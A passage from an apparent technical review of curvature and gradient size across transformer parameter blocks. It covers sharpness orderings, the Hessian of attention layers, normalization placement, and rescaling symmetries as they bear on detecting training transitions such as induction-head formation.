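where $B$ is the number of examples in the batch. The gradient here is not the one used for training. Wang and colleagues replace each correct answer with one drawn at random from the model's own predicted probabilities, then compute the gradient of the loss on those answers. With random answers of this kind, each example's gradient averages to zero. Products of gradients from different examples therefore cancel on average, leaving only each example's squared gradient.

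Those squares estimate the diagonal of the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian, the term that comes from the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. Average sharpness is therefore the trace of that part divided by the number of weights. It is quick to compute, but it is never negative, so it can't detect negative curvature like that at the start of the two-weight example.

The ordering, from flattest to sharpest, is

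$$\text{embedding} \ll \text{query-key} < \text{MLP} < \text{value-output} \ll \text{normalization}.$$

Dividing by the number of weights has a large effect on this ranking because the kinds of parameters differ so much in how many weights they have. The table below gives approximate counts for the smallest GPT-2 model. Its last column gives the factor by which Wang and colleagues later raised each learning rate.

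| Kind of parameter | Number of weights | Learning-rate multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 38.6 million | 10 |
| Query and key | 14.2 million | 8 |
| MLP | 56.6 million | 6 |
| Value and output | 14.2 million | 4 |
| Normalization | 19,200 | 1 |

The embedding has about 2,000 times as many weights as all the normalization steps together. Even if normalization weights were 1,000 times as sharp on average, the embedding would still have twice the trace. Ranking kinds of parameters by trace could therefore give a different order than ranking them by largest eigenvalue.

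Sharpness also varies much more within the embedding than within the other kinds of parameters. Wang and colleagues suggest that weights for frequent tokens are sharp and those for rare tokens are flat. If so, the embedding's measured sharpness will depend heavily on which tokens appear in the text used for the measurement.

The ordering was in place within the first 1,000 of 50,000 training steps, during learning-rate warmup, and lasted for the rest of training. At 480 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, 1,000 steps is about half a billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues' lowest estimate for when induction heads start to form is about one billion tokens. Their models were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the ordering appears before induction heads and does not result from them.

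Sharpness depended much less on a layer's depth than on the kind of parameter. Wang and colleagues found no clear trend when they averaged sharpness by layer in an eight-layer LLaMA model. The lasting order of sharpness among kinds of parameters is compatible with the shrinking differences that Zhang and colleagues reported, since blocks can keep their order while the differences between them shrink.

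To test whether the ordering matters for training, Wang and colleagues raised the learning rates of the flatter kinds of parameters by the multiples in the table. Models with up to 1.1 billion parameters reached the same loss in about half as many steps. In a LLaMA model with 250 million parameters, the final loss fell from 2.834 to 2.784. Doubling the learning rate of the normalization weights alone raised the final loss slightly, to 2.837.

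These results support a broad division between normalization weights and everything else, but they are weak evidence for the exact order. The team tried only three sets of multiples, all of which followed that order. With Adam-mini, a variant of Adam that uses less memory, the best multiples were 4 for the embedding, MLP and value-output weights and 1 for the query-key weights, which does not match the order.

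### Why larger weights have smaller derivatives

Wang and colleagues explain part of the ordering by the size of the weights. Suppose a network multiplies several numbers together, $y = x_1x_2\cdots x_n$, and the loss is some function $\varphi(y)$. Then

$$\frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial x_i} = \varphi'(y)\,\frac{y}{x_i}.$$

If $x_i$ doubles while the other factors shrink to keep $y$ the same, the derivative for $x_i$ halves. Average sharpness depends on the squared gradient, so it falls to a quarter. A transformer also multiplies many things together, although they are matrices and there are nonlinear steps between them. For an MLP matrix $W$ and the normalization weights $\gamma$ just before it, Wang and colleagues derive upper bounds proportional to

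$$\frac{\Psi^2}{D^2\lVert W\rVert^2} \quad\text{for } W, \qquad \frac{\Psi^2}{D\,\lVert\gamma\rVert^2} \quad\text{for } \gamma,$$

where $D$ is the width of the residual stream and $\Psi$ is the same in both. The factors $D^2$ and $D$ come from the number of weights. In a network of width 768, the bound for the normalization weights would be 768 times higher even if $W$ and $\gamma$ had the same norm. In practice, $\gamma$ had a smaller norm than the matrices, and it shrank as training went on, which widens the gap further.

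These bounds make the high rank of normalization weights unsurprising but don't prove it, because a quantity with a higher upper bound can still be smaller. They also don't determine the order of query-key and value-output weights, for which Wang and colleagues rely on a separate derivation of the curvature of attention.

The argument matters for locating transitions because weights usually change size during training. If a head's weights doubled and others shrank to compensate, the head's average sharpness could fall by three quarters without any change in what the network computes.

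### Gradient size by block

Gradient norms also differ persistently between parameter blocks. Tomihari and Sato (2025) call this variation "gradient heterogeneity" in *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization*. In their fine-tuning experiments, where already trained models learned a specific task, gradient norms varied far more between blocks in RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, than in the convolutional network ResNet18.

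In RoBERTa, blocks with large gradients also tended to have large top eigenvalues. Tomihari and Sato give an approximate reason. Suppose the weights are at a small displacement $\delta$ from a minimum, where the gradient is zero, and suppose that cross blocks are negligible. Then a block's gradient is roughly its curvature times its own displacement, $g_b \approx H_{bb}\delta_b$, so

$$\lVert g_b\rVert \lesssim \lVert H_{bb}\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert .$$

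When the weights are near a minimum and the Hessian's cross blocks are small, a block with little curvature must have a small gradient, while one with high curvature can have a large gradient. This reasoning suits fine-tuning better than early training, when the weights are far from any minimum and cross blocks may be large. Where it applies, gradient norm and sharpness are not independent evidence, so if both are high in the same head, the second measurement adds less support than it seems to.

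Tomihari and Sato use this correlation to explain why SGD does badly. Their bound on the number of steps SGD needs is proportional to the largest value, over the region where fine-tuning takes place, of

$$\sum_b \frac{\lVert g_b\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,\lVert H_{bb}\rVert .$$

For SGD, Tomihari and Sato average the blocks' curvatures, weighting each block by its share of the squared gradient. For an optimizer that uses only the sign of each slope, their simple stand-in for Adam, they weight each block by its share of the parameters. If two blocks of equal size have curvatures of 100 and 1, and the sharper one has 99% of the squared gradient, the average is about 99 for SGD and 50.5 for the sign-based method. The comparison is not quite even, because the bounds for the two methods measure the size of the remaining gradient differently. Tomihari and Sato acknowledge that using the same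 measure for both is less favourable to the sign-based method.

### Gradient size by depth

Where a transformer applies layer normalization (LN) partly determines how gradient size varies with depth. A Pre-LN model such as GPT-2 normalizes the input to each module but not the residual stream itself. A Post-LN model such as RoBERTa adds each module's output to the stream and then normalizes the sum.

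Training computes gradients backwards from the output, multiplying at each module by a matrix called the Jacobian, which describes how the module's output responds to small changes in its input. If $J_F$ is the Jacobian of the attention module or MLP and $J_{\mathrm{LN}}$ is that of the normalization, the Jacobian of the whole step is

$$I + J_F J_{\mathrm{LN}} \ \text{ for Pre-LN}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{LN}}(I + J_F) \ \text{ for Post-LN}.$$

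In the Pre-LN version, the identity matrix $I$ gives the gradient a path back that leaves it unchanged. In a Post-LN model, every path goes through $J_{\mathrm{LN}}$, which shrinks the gradient if the vector being normalized has a large spread. A 36-layer model has 72 such steps. If each one multiplied the gradient by 0.9, the part that bypasses the attention modules and MLPs would be about 2,000 times smaller when it reached the first layer.

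Tomihari and Sato expected gradients to be more unequal in Post-LN models than in Pre-LN models, and tested this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all values are equal and approaches 1 when a few values account for nearly everything. In a randomly initialized RoBERTa, the coefficient was 0.880 with Pre-LN and 0.941 with Post-LN. A coefficient of 0.88 would result if 12% of the blocks had equal gradients and the rest had none, and 0.94 if only 6% did. The pretrained Post-LN model had a coefficient of 0.944, so pretraining had not made its gradients more equal. Differences in gradient size may therefore not shrink in the way Zhang and colleagues reported for differences in curvature.

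Emadi (2026) cautions in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* that the Jacobians alone don't determine gradient size, because the other terms can cancel the identity path or add to it. For example, a chain that alternately multiplies its input by $1+a$ and $1-a$ has an identity term at every step, yet with $a = 0.5$ the gradient shrinks to about 0.6% of its original size over 36 steps.

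Emadi also trained GPT-2-style models with 774 million parameters, using three random seeds for each placement. The runs were short, at 2,000 steps and 131 million tokens. All three Pre-LN runs learned steadily. One Post-LN run learned too, but the other two got stuck at a high loss after about 250 steps. At the last checkpoint, the gradient norms of individual layers were:

| Run | Earlier layers | Final layers | Final loss |
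|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN, one seed | 0.15 in the first layer, then 0.02–0.06 | 0.02–0.06 | about 4.5 |
| Post-LN, the run that learned | 0.023 on average over the first 30 | 0.14–0.20 | 4.98 |
| Post-LN, the two stuck runs | at most 0.000007 in the first 34 | 0.04 in the last | about 7.67 |

Only the stuck Post-LN runs had gradients thousands of times smaller in nearly all layers than in the last one. Normalization placement alone doesn't explain this, because the Post-LN run that learned had early-layer gradients about the same size as those in the Pre-LN model, and only six to nine times smaller than in its own final layers. The experiment used three seeds and measured gradients after the failure, so it can't show whether the tiny gradients stopped the learning or resulted from whatever did. Emadi treats the profiles as descriptive.

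Even the moderate differences would make a search for the largest gradient unreliable. At this checkpoint, the search would pick the first layer of the Pre-LN model and one of the last layers of the Post-LN model, regardless of where new abilities were forming.

### Comparing each block with its own past

Curvature and gradient size differ between kinds of parameters throughout training, so a high value in one block is not evidence of a training transition. It is more useful to compare each block with its own earlier values, preferably as a ratio. For example, if the average sharpness of some normalization weights rises from 100 to 110 while that of a head's query weights rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the normalization weights show the larger absolute increase, but it is only 10%, while the sharpness of the query weights has quadrupled. Ratios only make sense for quantities that stay positive, such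 as gradient norms. The Hessian trace can cross zero, so it is better to divide its change by its normal variation between checkpoints.

New measurements of a block should be compared with its past trend rather than a fixed level. If its curvature has been rising by 5% per checkpoint for some time, another 5% rise continues that trend. Comparing heads within a layer also works best with weights of the same kind, such as one head's query weights against the other heads' query weights.

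The difference in curvature between attention weights is a reason to measure a head's matrices separately. Suppose the top Hessian eigenvalue is 10 for a head's value and output weights and 0.1 for its query and key weights, and the cross blocks between the two groups are zero. If the query-key eigenvalue rises tenfold to 1, the sharpness of the whole head stays at 10. A researcher who measured only whole heads could therefore miss a change in where an induction head attends.

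A block's statistics can also depart from their earlier values because of the training text. Emadi counted a gradient spike whenever the gradient norm for the whole network exceeded twice its recent median. Several spikes occurred at the same steps in runs with different seeds and with both normalization placements. All the runs used the same data in the same order, so particular batches of text are a likely cause. Retraining with a new seed won't rule out this kind of false alarm unless the data order changes too. Measuring on fixed text doesn't fully rule it out either, because an unusual training batch may have moved the weights further than usual.

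## Curvature of query-key and value-output weights in attention

In Wang and colleagues' ordering, query-key weights have lower average sharpness than value-output weights, but the ordering doesn't predict when the curvature of a particular head will rise or fall. Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh (2024), in *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?*, derived the exact Hessian of a single attention layer. In their formulas, curvature depends on how a head distributes its attention, and that distribution changes when an induction head forms.

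Their layer takes $n$ tokens, each a vector $x_j$ of width $D$. If position $i$ gives token $j$ a share $a_{ij}$ of its attention, the output at position $i$ is

$$f_i = W_V^\top m_i, \qquad m_i = \sum_j a_{ij}x_j .$$

The vector $m_i$ is the attention-weighted mean of the tokens. $W_V$ is a full $D \times D$ matrix here, which combines a head's value and output weights. The loss is the average squared difference between the outputs $f_i$ and their targets $y_i$.

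### Gauss-Newton and residual parts

The loss is a function of the network's outputs, and the outputs are a function of the weights. The chain rule therefore splits each block of the Hessian into two terms. For parameter blocks $b$ and $c$, let $F_k$ be the $k$-th output number, and let $J_b$ hold the first derivatives of all the outputs with respect to block $b$. Then

$$H_{bc} = \underbrace{J_b^\top\,\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial F^2}\,J_c}_{\text{Gauss-Newton part}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial F_k}\,\frac{\partial^2 F_k}{\partial\theta_b\,\partial\theta_c}}_{\text{residual part}} .$$

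The Gauss-Newton part is what the Hessian would be if the outputs changed linearly with the weights. With squared error or cross-entropy, its diagonal blocks have no negative eigenvalues. The residual part comes from the curvature of the outputs as a function of the weights and can have either sign. With squared error, it is proportional to the errors $e_i = f_i - y_i$, so it vanishes when every output is correct.

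The Hessian in the two-weight example splits the same way. Its diagonal blocks, $b^2$ and $a^2$, come entirely from the Gauss-Newton part. Its cross block, $2ab-1$, is the sum of $ab$ from the Gauss-Newton part and $ab-1$ from the residual part. At the start of training these terms are 0.01 and −0.99, so the negative curvature along which training leaves the plateau comes from the residual part.

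### The value block

The attention shares don't depend on $W_V$, so the outputs are linear in $W_V$ and their second derivative with respect to it is zero. That is why the value block has no residual part. What remains is

$$H_{VV} = \frac{2}{nD}\Big(\sum_i m_i m_i^\top\Big)\otimes I_D .$$

The symbol $\otimes I_D$ means that the bracketed matrix appears $D$ times along the diagonal, once for each output dimension. The trace of the block is twice the average squared length of the means $m_i$, so value curvature depends on the tokens only through their attention-weighted mean.

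This result requires the rest of the network to be linear or piecewise linear in the attention layer's output, as an MLP with ReLU activations is. If a normalization step or another attention layer follows, the value block generally has a residual part too. When Ormaniec and colleagues measured deeper models, they found a residual part in every layer except the last.

### The query block

Query weights affect the output less directly. Suppose they change by a small matrix $\Delta$:

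1. The query at position $i$ changes by $\Delta^\top x_i$, so the score for token $j$ changes by $u_i^\top x_j$, where $u_i = W_K\Delta^\top x_i/\sqrt{d_K}$ and $d_K$ is the length of a query vector.
2. The softmax moves attention toward tokens whose scores rose more than average, in proportion to the attention they already had.
3. The mean $m_i$ therefore moves by $C_i u_i$, where $C_i$ is the second central moment of the attended tokens, a measure of their spread:

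$$C_i = \sum_j a_{ij}(x_j-m_i)(x_j-m_i)^\top .$$

4. The value weights turn this into an output change of $W_V^\top C_i u_i$.

If $\delta$ is $\Delta$ written out as a vector, the curvature along it is

$$\delta^\top H_{QQ}\,\delta = \frac{2}{nD}\sum_i \big\lVert W_V^\top C_i u_i\big\rVert^2 + \frac{2}{nD}\sum_i e_i^\top W_V^\top t_i .$$

The first sum is the Gauss-Newton part, and it depends on the square of the spread. The second is the residual part. It contains the third central moment, which measures how lopsided the attended tokens are around their mean:

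$$t_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\big((x_j-m_i)^\top u_i\big)^2 (x_j-m_i).$$

The key block has the same structure with queries and keys exchanged. If a position attends to only one token, the mean is that token and both central moments are zero. Small changes to the scores then do not change the output, and that position adds no curvature to the query and key blocks.

Since $u_i$ contains the key weights, doubling those weights quadruples the query curvature, even when the query weights are halved to keep the layer's output unchanged. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) proves a more general form of this output invariance.

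Gradients follow a similar pattern. The query gradient contains the spread to the first power instead of squared, while the value gradient contains the mean. Ormaniec and colleagues connect this to a 2020 observation by Liu and colleagues that query and key gradients are smaller than value gradients.

### Attention on two tokens

Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens that are one unit apart, at 0 and 1. It gives a share $p$ to the token at 1 and $1-p$ to the other. The mean is $p$, the spread is $p(1-p)$, and the third central moment is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$. Suppose also that the value weight is 1, the correct output is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The curvature of the loss with respect to the difference between the two scores is then:

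| Attention $p$ on the correct token | Spread | Third central moment | Gauss-Newton part | Residual part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0900 | 0.072 | 0.0081 | −0.0648 | −0.0567 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0.79 | 0.1659 | −0.096 | 0.0275 | 0.0202 | 0.0477 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | −0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

The query curvature is this total multiplied by the square of the key weight. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the spread falls about 25-fold. The Gauss-Newton part is proportional to the square of the spread, so it falls about 640-fold if all else stays fixed. The third moment is zero at $p=0.5$, is largest in magnitude near $p=0.79$, and then shrinks. The residual part also shrinks because the error does.

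The total is negative whenever $p$ is below one third. A head that gives little attention to the correct token can therefore have negative curvature in its query weights alone, at least with this loss.

### As a head sharpens its attention

A new head usually spreads its attention over many tokens, so the two-token example leaves out the beginning of the process. Suppose a head attends to 100 tokens whose vectors have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular. It starts with equal attention on each token and gradually shifts attention to one of them, while the other 99 always share the rest equally.

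The largest spread in any direction is about 0.01 at the start, 0.25 when the chosen token has half the attention, and 0.01 again when it has 99%. If the key and value weights stay fixed and scale all directions equally, the query weights' largest Gauss-Newton curvature from this position rises about 640-fold and then falls by the same factor. Meanwhile, the squared length of the mean rises from 0.01 to 0.98, so the value curvature from this position rises nearly 100-fold and stays high.

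If real heads behave this way, the query-key curvature of an induction head would rise and fall while the head forms, and its value curvature would stay raised afterwards. A researcher who compared only the beginning and end of training might see almost no change in query-key curvature, even though the head had learned where to attend. Researchers could also miss the temporary rise if it happened between two checkpoints, as they can with a temporary rise in the gradient norm.

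This rise and fall is inferred from the formulas, not measured. Ormaniec and colleagues suggest that attention moments could help explain how the Hessian evolves during training, but they measured untrained networks and did not follow a head as its attention sharpened. Weights also change size during training, which could shift or hide the peak. An induction head may attend sharply where a pattern repeats and diffusely elsewhere, so an average over ordinary text could show little of the fall.

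### The product of queries and keys

Because an attention score is a product of a query and a key, the residual part has an additional term, which appears only in the cross block between the query weights and the key weights. This term depends on the error, the value weights and the spread of attention, and it depends on the query and key weights only through their effect on where the head attends. The other terms in the query and key blocks shrink when those weights are small, so this term can dominate early in training.

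Suppose the score difference in the two-token example is $qk$, where the query weight $q$ and the key weight $k$ are both 0.1. Attention is then almost evenly divided between the tokens. Each weight has a curvature of about 0.0006 on its own, but the cross block is about −0.124, and the eigenvalues of the joint Hessian are about 0.124 and −0.123. Measuring the weights separately would miss nearly all the curvature, as it did at the start of the original two-weight example.

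Measuring a head's query and key weights as one block avoids this problem, and measuring them separately can then show which one changed. Ormaniec and colleagues found that the extra term's eigenvalues come in pairs of equal size and opposite sign, each repeated $d_K$ times, or 64 times for a GPT-2 head. These pairs cancel in the trace of the combined block, so detecting the term requires measuring the block's largest and smallest eigenvalues.

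This term arises only because the query and key weights are separate matrices. Attention scores depend on these weights only through their product $W_QW_K^\top$, so a single matrix could replace the pair. Ormaniec and colleagues derived the Hessian for that version and found that the term disappears. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different curvature if one stores the product as a single matrix and the other stores it as two factors.

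The softmax, by contrast, can contribute nothing. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) points out that the second derivative of a softmax over two equal scores is zero, as in the $p=0.5$ row above, while the product term can still be nonzero. It also warns that a large residual part between queries and keys doesn't show that the softmax is responsible, or that the curvature makes training unstable.

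### Measurements on untrained models

Ormaniec and colleagues derived their formulas for one attention layer with squared error. To test whether the formulas apply more widely, they used cross-entropy loss and a single GPT-2 block with one attention head and an MLP. The task was to add five-digit numbers by predicting the next token. They varied the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the initial embeddings, repeated each setting 20 times, and measured the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of each diagonal block.

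The formulas predict that value curvature grows as $\sigma^2$, because the mean appears twice. They also predict that the Gauss-Newton part of the query block grows as $\sigma^6$ and the residual part as $\sigma^5$, if the errors stay the same size. The value block did follow the second power, and the query block as a whole followed roughly the fifth. Doubling the embeddings would then multiply value curvature by 4 and query curvature by about 32.

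The fifth power suggests that most of the query block's curvature came from the residual part, at least in this untrained model with large errors. The average sharpness of Wang and colleagues measures only the Gauss-Newton part, so it could miss most of the query curvature just when a head is starting to learn.

In another experiment, with a model only 16 dimensions wide and GPT-2's initialization, the entries of the query block were about 100 times smaller than those of the value block. Ormaniec and colleagues attribute this to embedding values below 1, which become much smaller when raised to a higher power. For a value of 0.2, for example, the fifth power is 125 times smaller than the second. Other factors in the formulas also affect the ratio, so the close match between 125 and the observed 100 is partly luck.

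In models with several layers, the blocks grew at the predicted rates in every layer as long as $\sigma$ was below 1, but they were smaller in earlier layers. When $\sigma$ was above 1, the blocks in every layer but the last began to grow faster than the single-layer formulas predict. An untrained model without normalization can therefore have less curvature in its early heads because of scale alone.

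### Removing the softmax and adding normalization

Ormaniec and colleagues tested the role of the softmax by removing it, so that the raw scores multiplied the values directly. The query and value blocks then had entries of similar size. Its removal mainly affected the query block, which suggests that the softmax causes most of the 100-fold difference.

Without the softmax, every Gauss-Newton block depends on the same power of the tokens, and the residual part disappears from all the diagonal blocks. So in a single layer, any negative curvature in the diagonal block for the query weights comes from the softmax. Ormaniec and colleagues think this could explain why Park and Kim found more negative eigenvalues in vision transformers than in convolutional networks. Their derivation supports the idea, but they did not test it on those networks.

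Adding Pre-LN brought the growth rates of the two blocks much closer together, which makes sense because normalizing the tokens before attention removes most of the effect of embedding scale. The 100-fold difference came from a model without normalization, so it isn't a good estimate for GPT-2 or other Pre-LN models.

The dependence on attention moments remains even with normalization, though. Normalization controls the length of each token's vector, but a head can still spread its attention widely or concentrate it on one token. The predicted pulse could therefore occur in a Pre-LN model too.

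### The output matrix and multiple heads

Real heads have separate value and output matrices instead of one full $W_V$. If $W_O$ is the output matrix, a head's output is

$$f_i = W_O^\top W_V^\top m_i .$$

In an appendix, Ormaniec and colleagues note that this has the form of a two-layer linear network whose input is $m_i$. So the value and output diagonal blocks still have no residual part in a single layer. For squared error, the curvatures along a change $\Delta$ in the value matrix and in the output matrix are

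$$\frac{2}{nD}\sum_i\lVert W_O^\top\Delta^\top m_i\rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2}{nD}\sum_i\lVert \Delta^\top W_V^\top m_i\rVert^2 .$$

The curvature of the value and output matrices each depends on the size of the other matrix. If a head writes more strongly because its output weights grow, the curvature of its value weights rises even if those weights don't change. The cross block between the two matrices has a residual part, as the cross block between $a$ and $b$ does in the two-weight example, so measuring value and output weights together is as useful as measuring queries and keys together.

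There is little evidence beyond these formulas. Ormaniec and colleagues did not measure the output matrix separately, and Wang and colleagues combined it with the value weights in their sharpness ordering. Both groups could therefore easily have missed a difference between the value and output matrices during training.

The same appendix covers layers with several heads. Because the heads' outputs are added, the second derivative of the output with respect to weights in two different heads is zero. Cross blocks between heads in the same layer therefore have only a Gauss-Newton part. In a layer with 12 heads, 132 of the 144 head-by-head blocks are cross blocks. As with the value block, this result holds only if everything after the layer is linear. It also doesn't apply to a previous-token head and an induction head, which are in different layers.

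### The full transformer block

Petrov, Kiselev and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Curvature Gap*, extended the derivation to a whole Post-LN block with attention, an MLP, residual connections and two normalization steps. If $S$ is the sum that enters the final normalization and $Z$ is the block's output, the second derivatives that make up the residual part are

$$\frac{\partial^2 Z}{\partial\theta_b\,\partial\theta_c} = J_Z\,\frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial\theta_b\,\partial\theta_c} + H_Z\!\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial\theta_b},\frac{\partial S}{\partial\theta_c}\right],$$

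where $J_Z$ and $H_Z$ are the first and second derivatives of the normalization. The first term carries forward the curvature of attention, the MLP and the first normalization. The second is the curvature of the final normalization, which affects every pair of weight matrices in the block.

Normalization isn't linear, so adding it gives the curvature of the value weights a residual part even when no other attention layer follows. Normalization also divides by the spread of a token's values across its dimensions, so halving that spread quadruples the normalization's second derivative. A head's curvature can therefore change because the vectors in the residual stream change, even if the head's own weights and attention pattern stay the same.

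Petrov and colleagues compared their formulas with automatic differentiation on very small blocks, such as one with 6 tokens and a width of 16, and found relative errors of at most about $1.6\times10^{-7}$. This strongly supports their first derivatives and their normalization formulas. For the full Hessian, however, they also computed the residual term with automatic differentiation, so the agreement is weak evidence for their formula for that term.

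They also derived upper limits on curvature and concluded that attention may have less curvature in longer texts. The proof uses the softmax's derivative when attention is spread equally over all $n$ tokens, which has size $1/n$, or 0.001 for 1,000 tokens. But if a head in the same text divides its attention equally between just two tokens, the derivative has size 0.5. The conclusion is therefore unreliable for induction heads, which concentrate on a few tokens. In the paper's theorem, the limit on value curvature grows with the fourth power of the input, but in the proof it grows with the second power, which agrees with Ormaniec and colleagues.

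The only experiment that follows training is small. Petrov and colleagues trained an image classifier with one transformer block on the MNIST handwritten digits and plotted the entries of its Hessian before and after training. The entries grew overall, and those in the value block remained the largest.

The paper presents this as confirmation of the predicted growth rates, but the experiment can't test those rates because it didn't vary the size of the input. The model had one head and no separate output matrix, and the derivation holds the normalization weights fixed, although Wang and colleagues found that these are the sharpest kind of parameter. The experiment suggests that the value block can stay dominant through training, but it provides no evidence about what happens in a head's query-key weights while the head forms.

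## Why curvature cannot be compared across layers without a choice of scale

A head's attention scores depend on its query and key weights only through their product, so training can make one matrix larger and the other smaller by the same factor without changing what the network computes. This rescaling, called a rescaling symmetry, does change the gradient and curvature of both matrices, so a raw measurement partly reflects how the head's scale is divided between them.

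### Multiplying and dividing one head's weights by 10

Multiply one head's query weights by 10 and divide its key weights by 10, treating any biases the same way. Every query vector becomes 10 times longer and every key vector 10 times shorter, so their dot products stay the same. So do the attention pattern, the head's output and the loss on any text. For a general factor $c$,

$$L(cW_Q,\; W_K/c) = L(W_Q, W_K).$$

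Now differentiate both sides with respect to $W_Q$. By the chain rule, the left side is $c$ times the query gradient at the new weights, and the right side is the old query gradient. The new gradient is therefore the old one divided by $c$. Each further derivative adds another factor, which gives

$$H'_{QQ} = \frac{H_{QQ}}{c^2}, \qquad H'_{KK} = c^2H_{KK}, \qquad H'_{QK} = H_{QK}.$$

With $c = 10$:

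| | Query weights | Key weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | × 10 | × 1/10 |
| Gradient norm | × 1/10 | × 10 |
| Diagonal Hessian block | × 1/100 | × 100 |

If the two diagonal blocks had the same sharpness before the change, their sharpness now differs by a factor of 10,000. Every head in every layer has its own free scale factor, so the ratio between the query curvatures of two layers can take any positive value without changing the network's function.

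Shares of the top eigenvector also depend on the choice of scale. At the end of training in the two-weight example, $a=b=1$, the sharpness is 2, and each weight has half of the top eigenvector. Changing the weights to $a=10$ and $b=0.1$ keeps the product at 1 but raises the sharpness to 100.01 and gives $b$ a share of 99.99%.

Rescaling changes the sizes of the eigenvalues but not how many are positive, negative or zero, a result known as Sylvester's law of inertia. Counting a head's negative eigenvalues is therefore safer than comparing their sizes.

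### Other pairs of weights

The same derivation applies to a head's value and output weights, because the head's output depends on them only through their product. If the value weights are multiplied by 10 and the output weights are divided by 10, the diagonal curvature block for the value weights shrinks by a factor of 100 and the block for the output weights grows by a factor of 100.

In an MLP, a nonlinear function sits between the up projection (the first matrix) and the down projection (the second), so the symmetry depends on that function. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, allows it exactly, since multiplying the input by 10 multiplies the output by 10. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother function that doesn't allow it exactly. For an input of 1, GELU gives 0.84, but multiplying the input by 10 and dividing the output by 10 gives 1.00. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim,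 2026) therefore leaves the up and down projections of GELU networks out of its list of exact pairs. Llama-style models use a three-matrix MLP called SwiGLU, in which a gate matrix controls how much of the up projection's output gets through. In SwiGLU, the up and down projections form an exact pair as long as the gate stays fixed.

Normalization weights and the MLP matrix that follows them are another pair that can be rescaled against each other without changing the model's output. Some of the curvature gap that Wang and colleagues found between normalization weights and everything else may therefore come from how training divided the scale between the two.

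### The general matrix symmetry

Rescaling is the simplest case of a much larger symmetry. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey of such symmetries, describe the general form. For any invertible matrix $G$ that mixes the head's internal dimensions,

$$(W_QG)\,(W_KG^{-\top})^\top = W_QW_K^\top, \qquad (W_VG)\,(G^{-1}W_O) = W_VW_O .$$

A GPT-2 head has 64 internal dimensions, so $G$ has 4,096 entries for the query-key pair and another 4,096 for the value-output pair. In total, 8,192 of the 196,608 dimensions in the head's weight space, about 4%, have no effect on its function.

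The loss can still have curvature along these directions. At the start of the two-weight example, raising $a$ and lowering $b$ by the same small amount is, to first order, a pure rescaling. This is also the direction of the top eigenvector, with eigenvalue 0.99. The loss is constant along the curve $ab = 0.01$, but a straight step leaves that curve, and the eigenvalue measures how quickly the loss then rises. This direction remains the sharpest until $ab$ reaches 0.5, so throughout the plateau the network's sharpness measures curvature along a direction in which nothing is being learned.

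Many current models use rotary position embeddings, or RoPE, which restrict the query-key symmetry. RoPE rotates pairs of dimensions in each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. The mixing matrix $G$ then cancels only if applying it before the rotation gives the same result as applying it after. Scaling by a single number always meets this condition, so the factor-of-10 example still works. If RoPE rotates all 64 dimensions as 32 pairs, each at a different speed, $G$ can only rotate and rescale within each pair, which leaves 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. RoPE doesn't affect the value-output symmetry.

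Grouped-query attention restricts both symmetries. Query heads that share a key head must share a rescaling factor. This makes comparison a little easier, because rescaling can't change how the query heads in a group rank by gradient size.

### From sharp minima to adaptive sharpness

The problem first came up in a debate about generalization. Many researchers expected a network to do better on new data if training ended at a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues replied in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that rescaling the weights can make a minimum sharper without changing any prediction, so sharpness alone can't explain how well a network generalizes.

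One response was to redefine sharpness. Kwon and colleagues proposed adaptive sharpness in 2021, and Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested it on modern networks, mostly transformers. Adaptive sharpness lets each weight move in proportion to its own size. For a radius $\rho$, the worst-case version is the largest rise in loss,

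$$\max_{\lVert \delta/|w| \rVert \le \rho} L(w+\delta) - L(w),$$

where the division is weight by weight. If a symmetry makes a weight 10 times larger, the permitted step also becomes 10 times larger, so the same set of functions stays within reach and the result doesn't change. An average-case version uses random steps instead of the worst one. For a small radius it is approximately

$$\frac{\rho^2}{2}\sum_i w_i^2H_{ii},$$

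which is the Hessian trace with each diagonal entry multiplied by the square of its weight.

The average-case version is better for studying training transitions because the gradient's contribution cancels. Away from a minimum, the gradient dominates the worst-case version at small radii, so what that version measures would change as the model moved through a transition.

Adaptive sharpness still depends on several things besides the function's response to its weights:

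- **The size of the logits.** Once a classifier gets every training example right, enlarging its output weights makes it more confident and drives adaptive sharpness toward zero. Dividing the logits by their standard deviation removes this effect.
- **The measurement settings.** The text or images, the radius, and the choice between worst-case and average-case can all change the result. In a simple model that Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed, different definitions showed entirely different trends.
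- **The head's internal axes.** Rotating a head's 64 dimensions changes the individual weights and can therefore change adaptive sharpness. Ordinary sharpness has the opposite weakness, since it survives rotation but not rescaling.

Adaptive sharpness is invariant to rescaling, but it can still be uninformative about generalization. Across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large image collection, its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. In general, it followed training settings such as the learning rate more closely than generalization. These comparisons used finished models, so they don't show how well adaptive sharpness would locate a transition during training.

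### How much gradient rankings change

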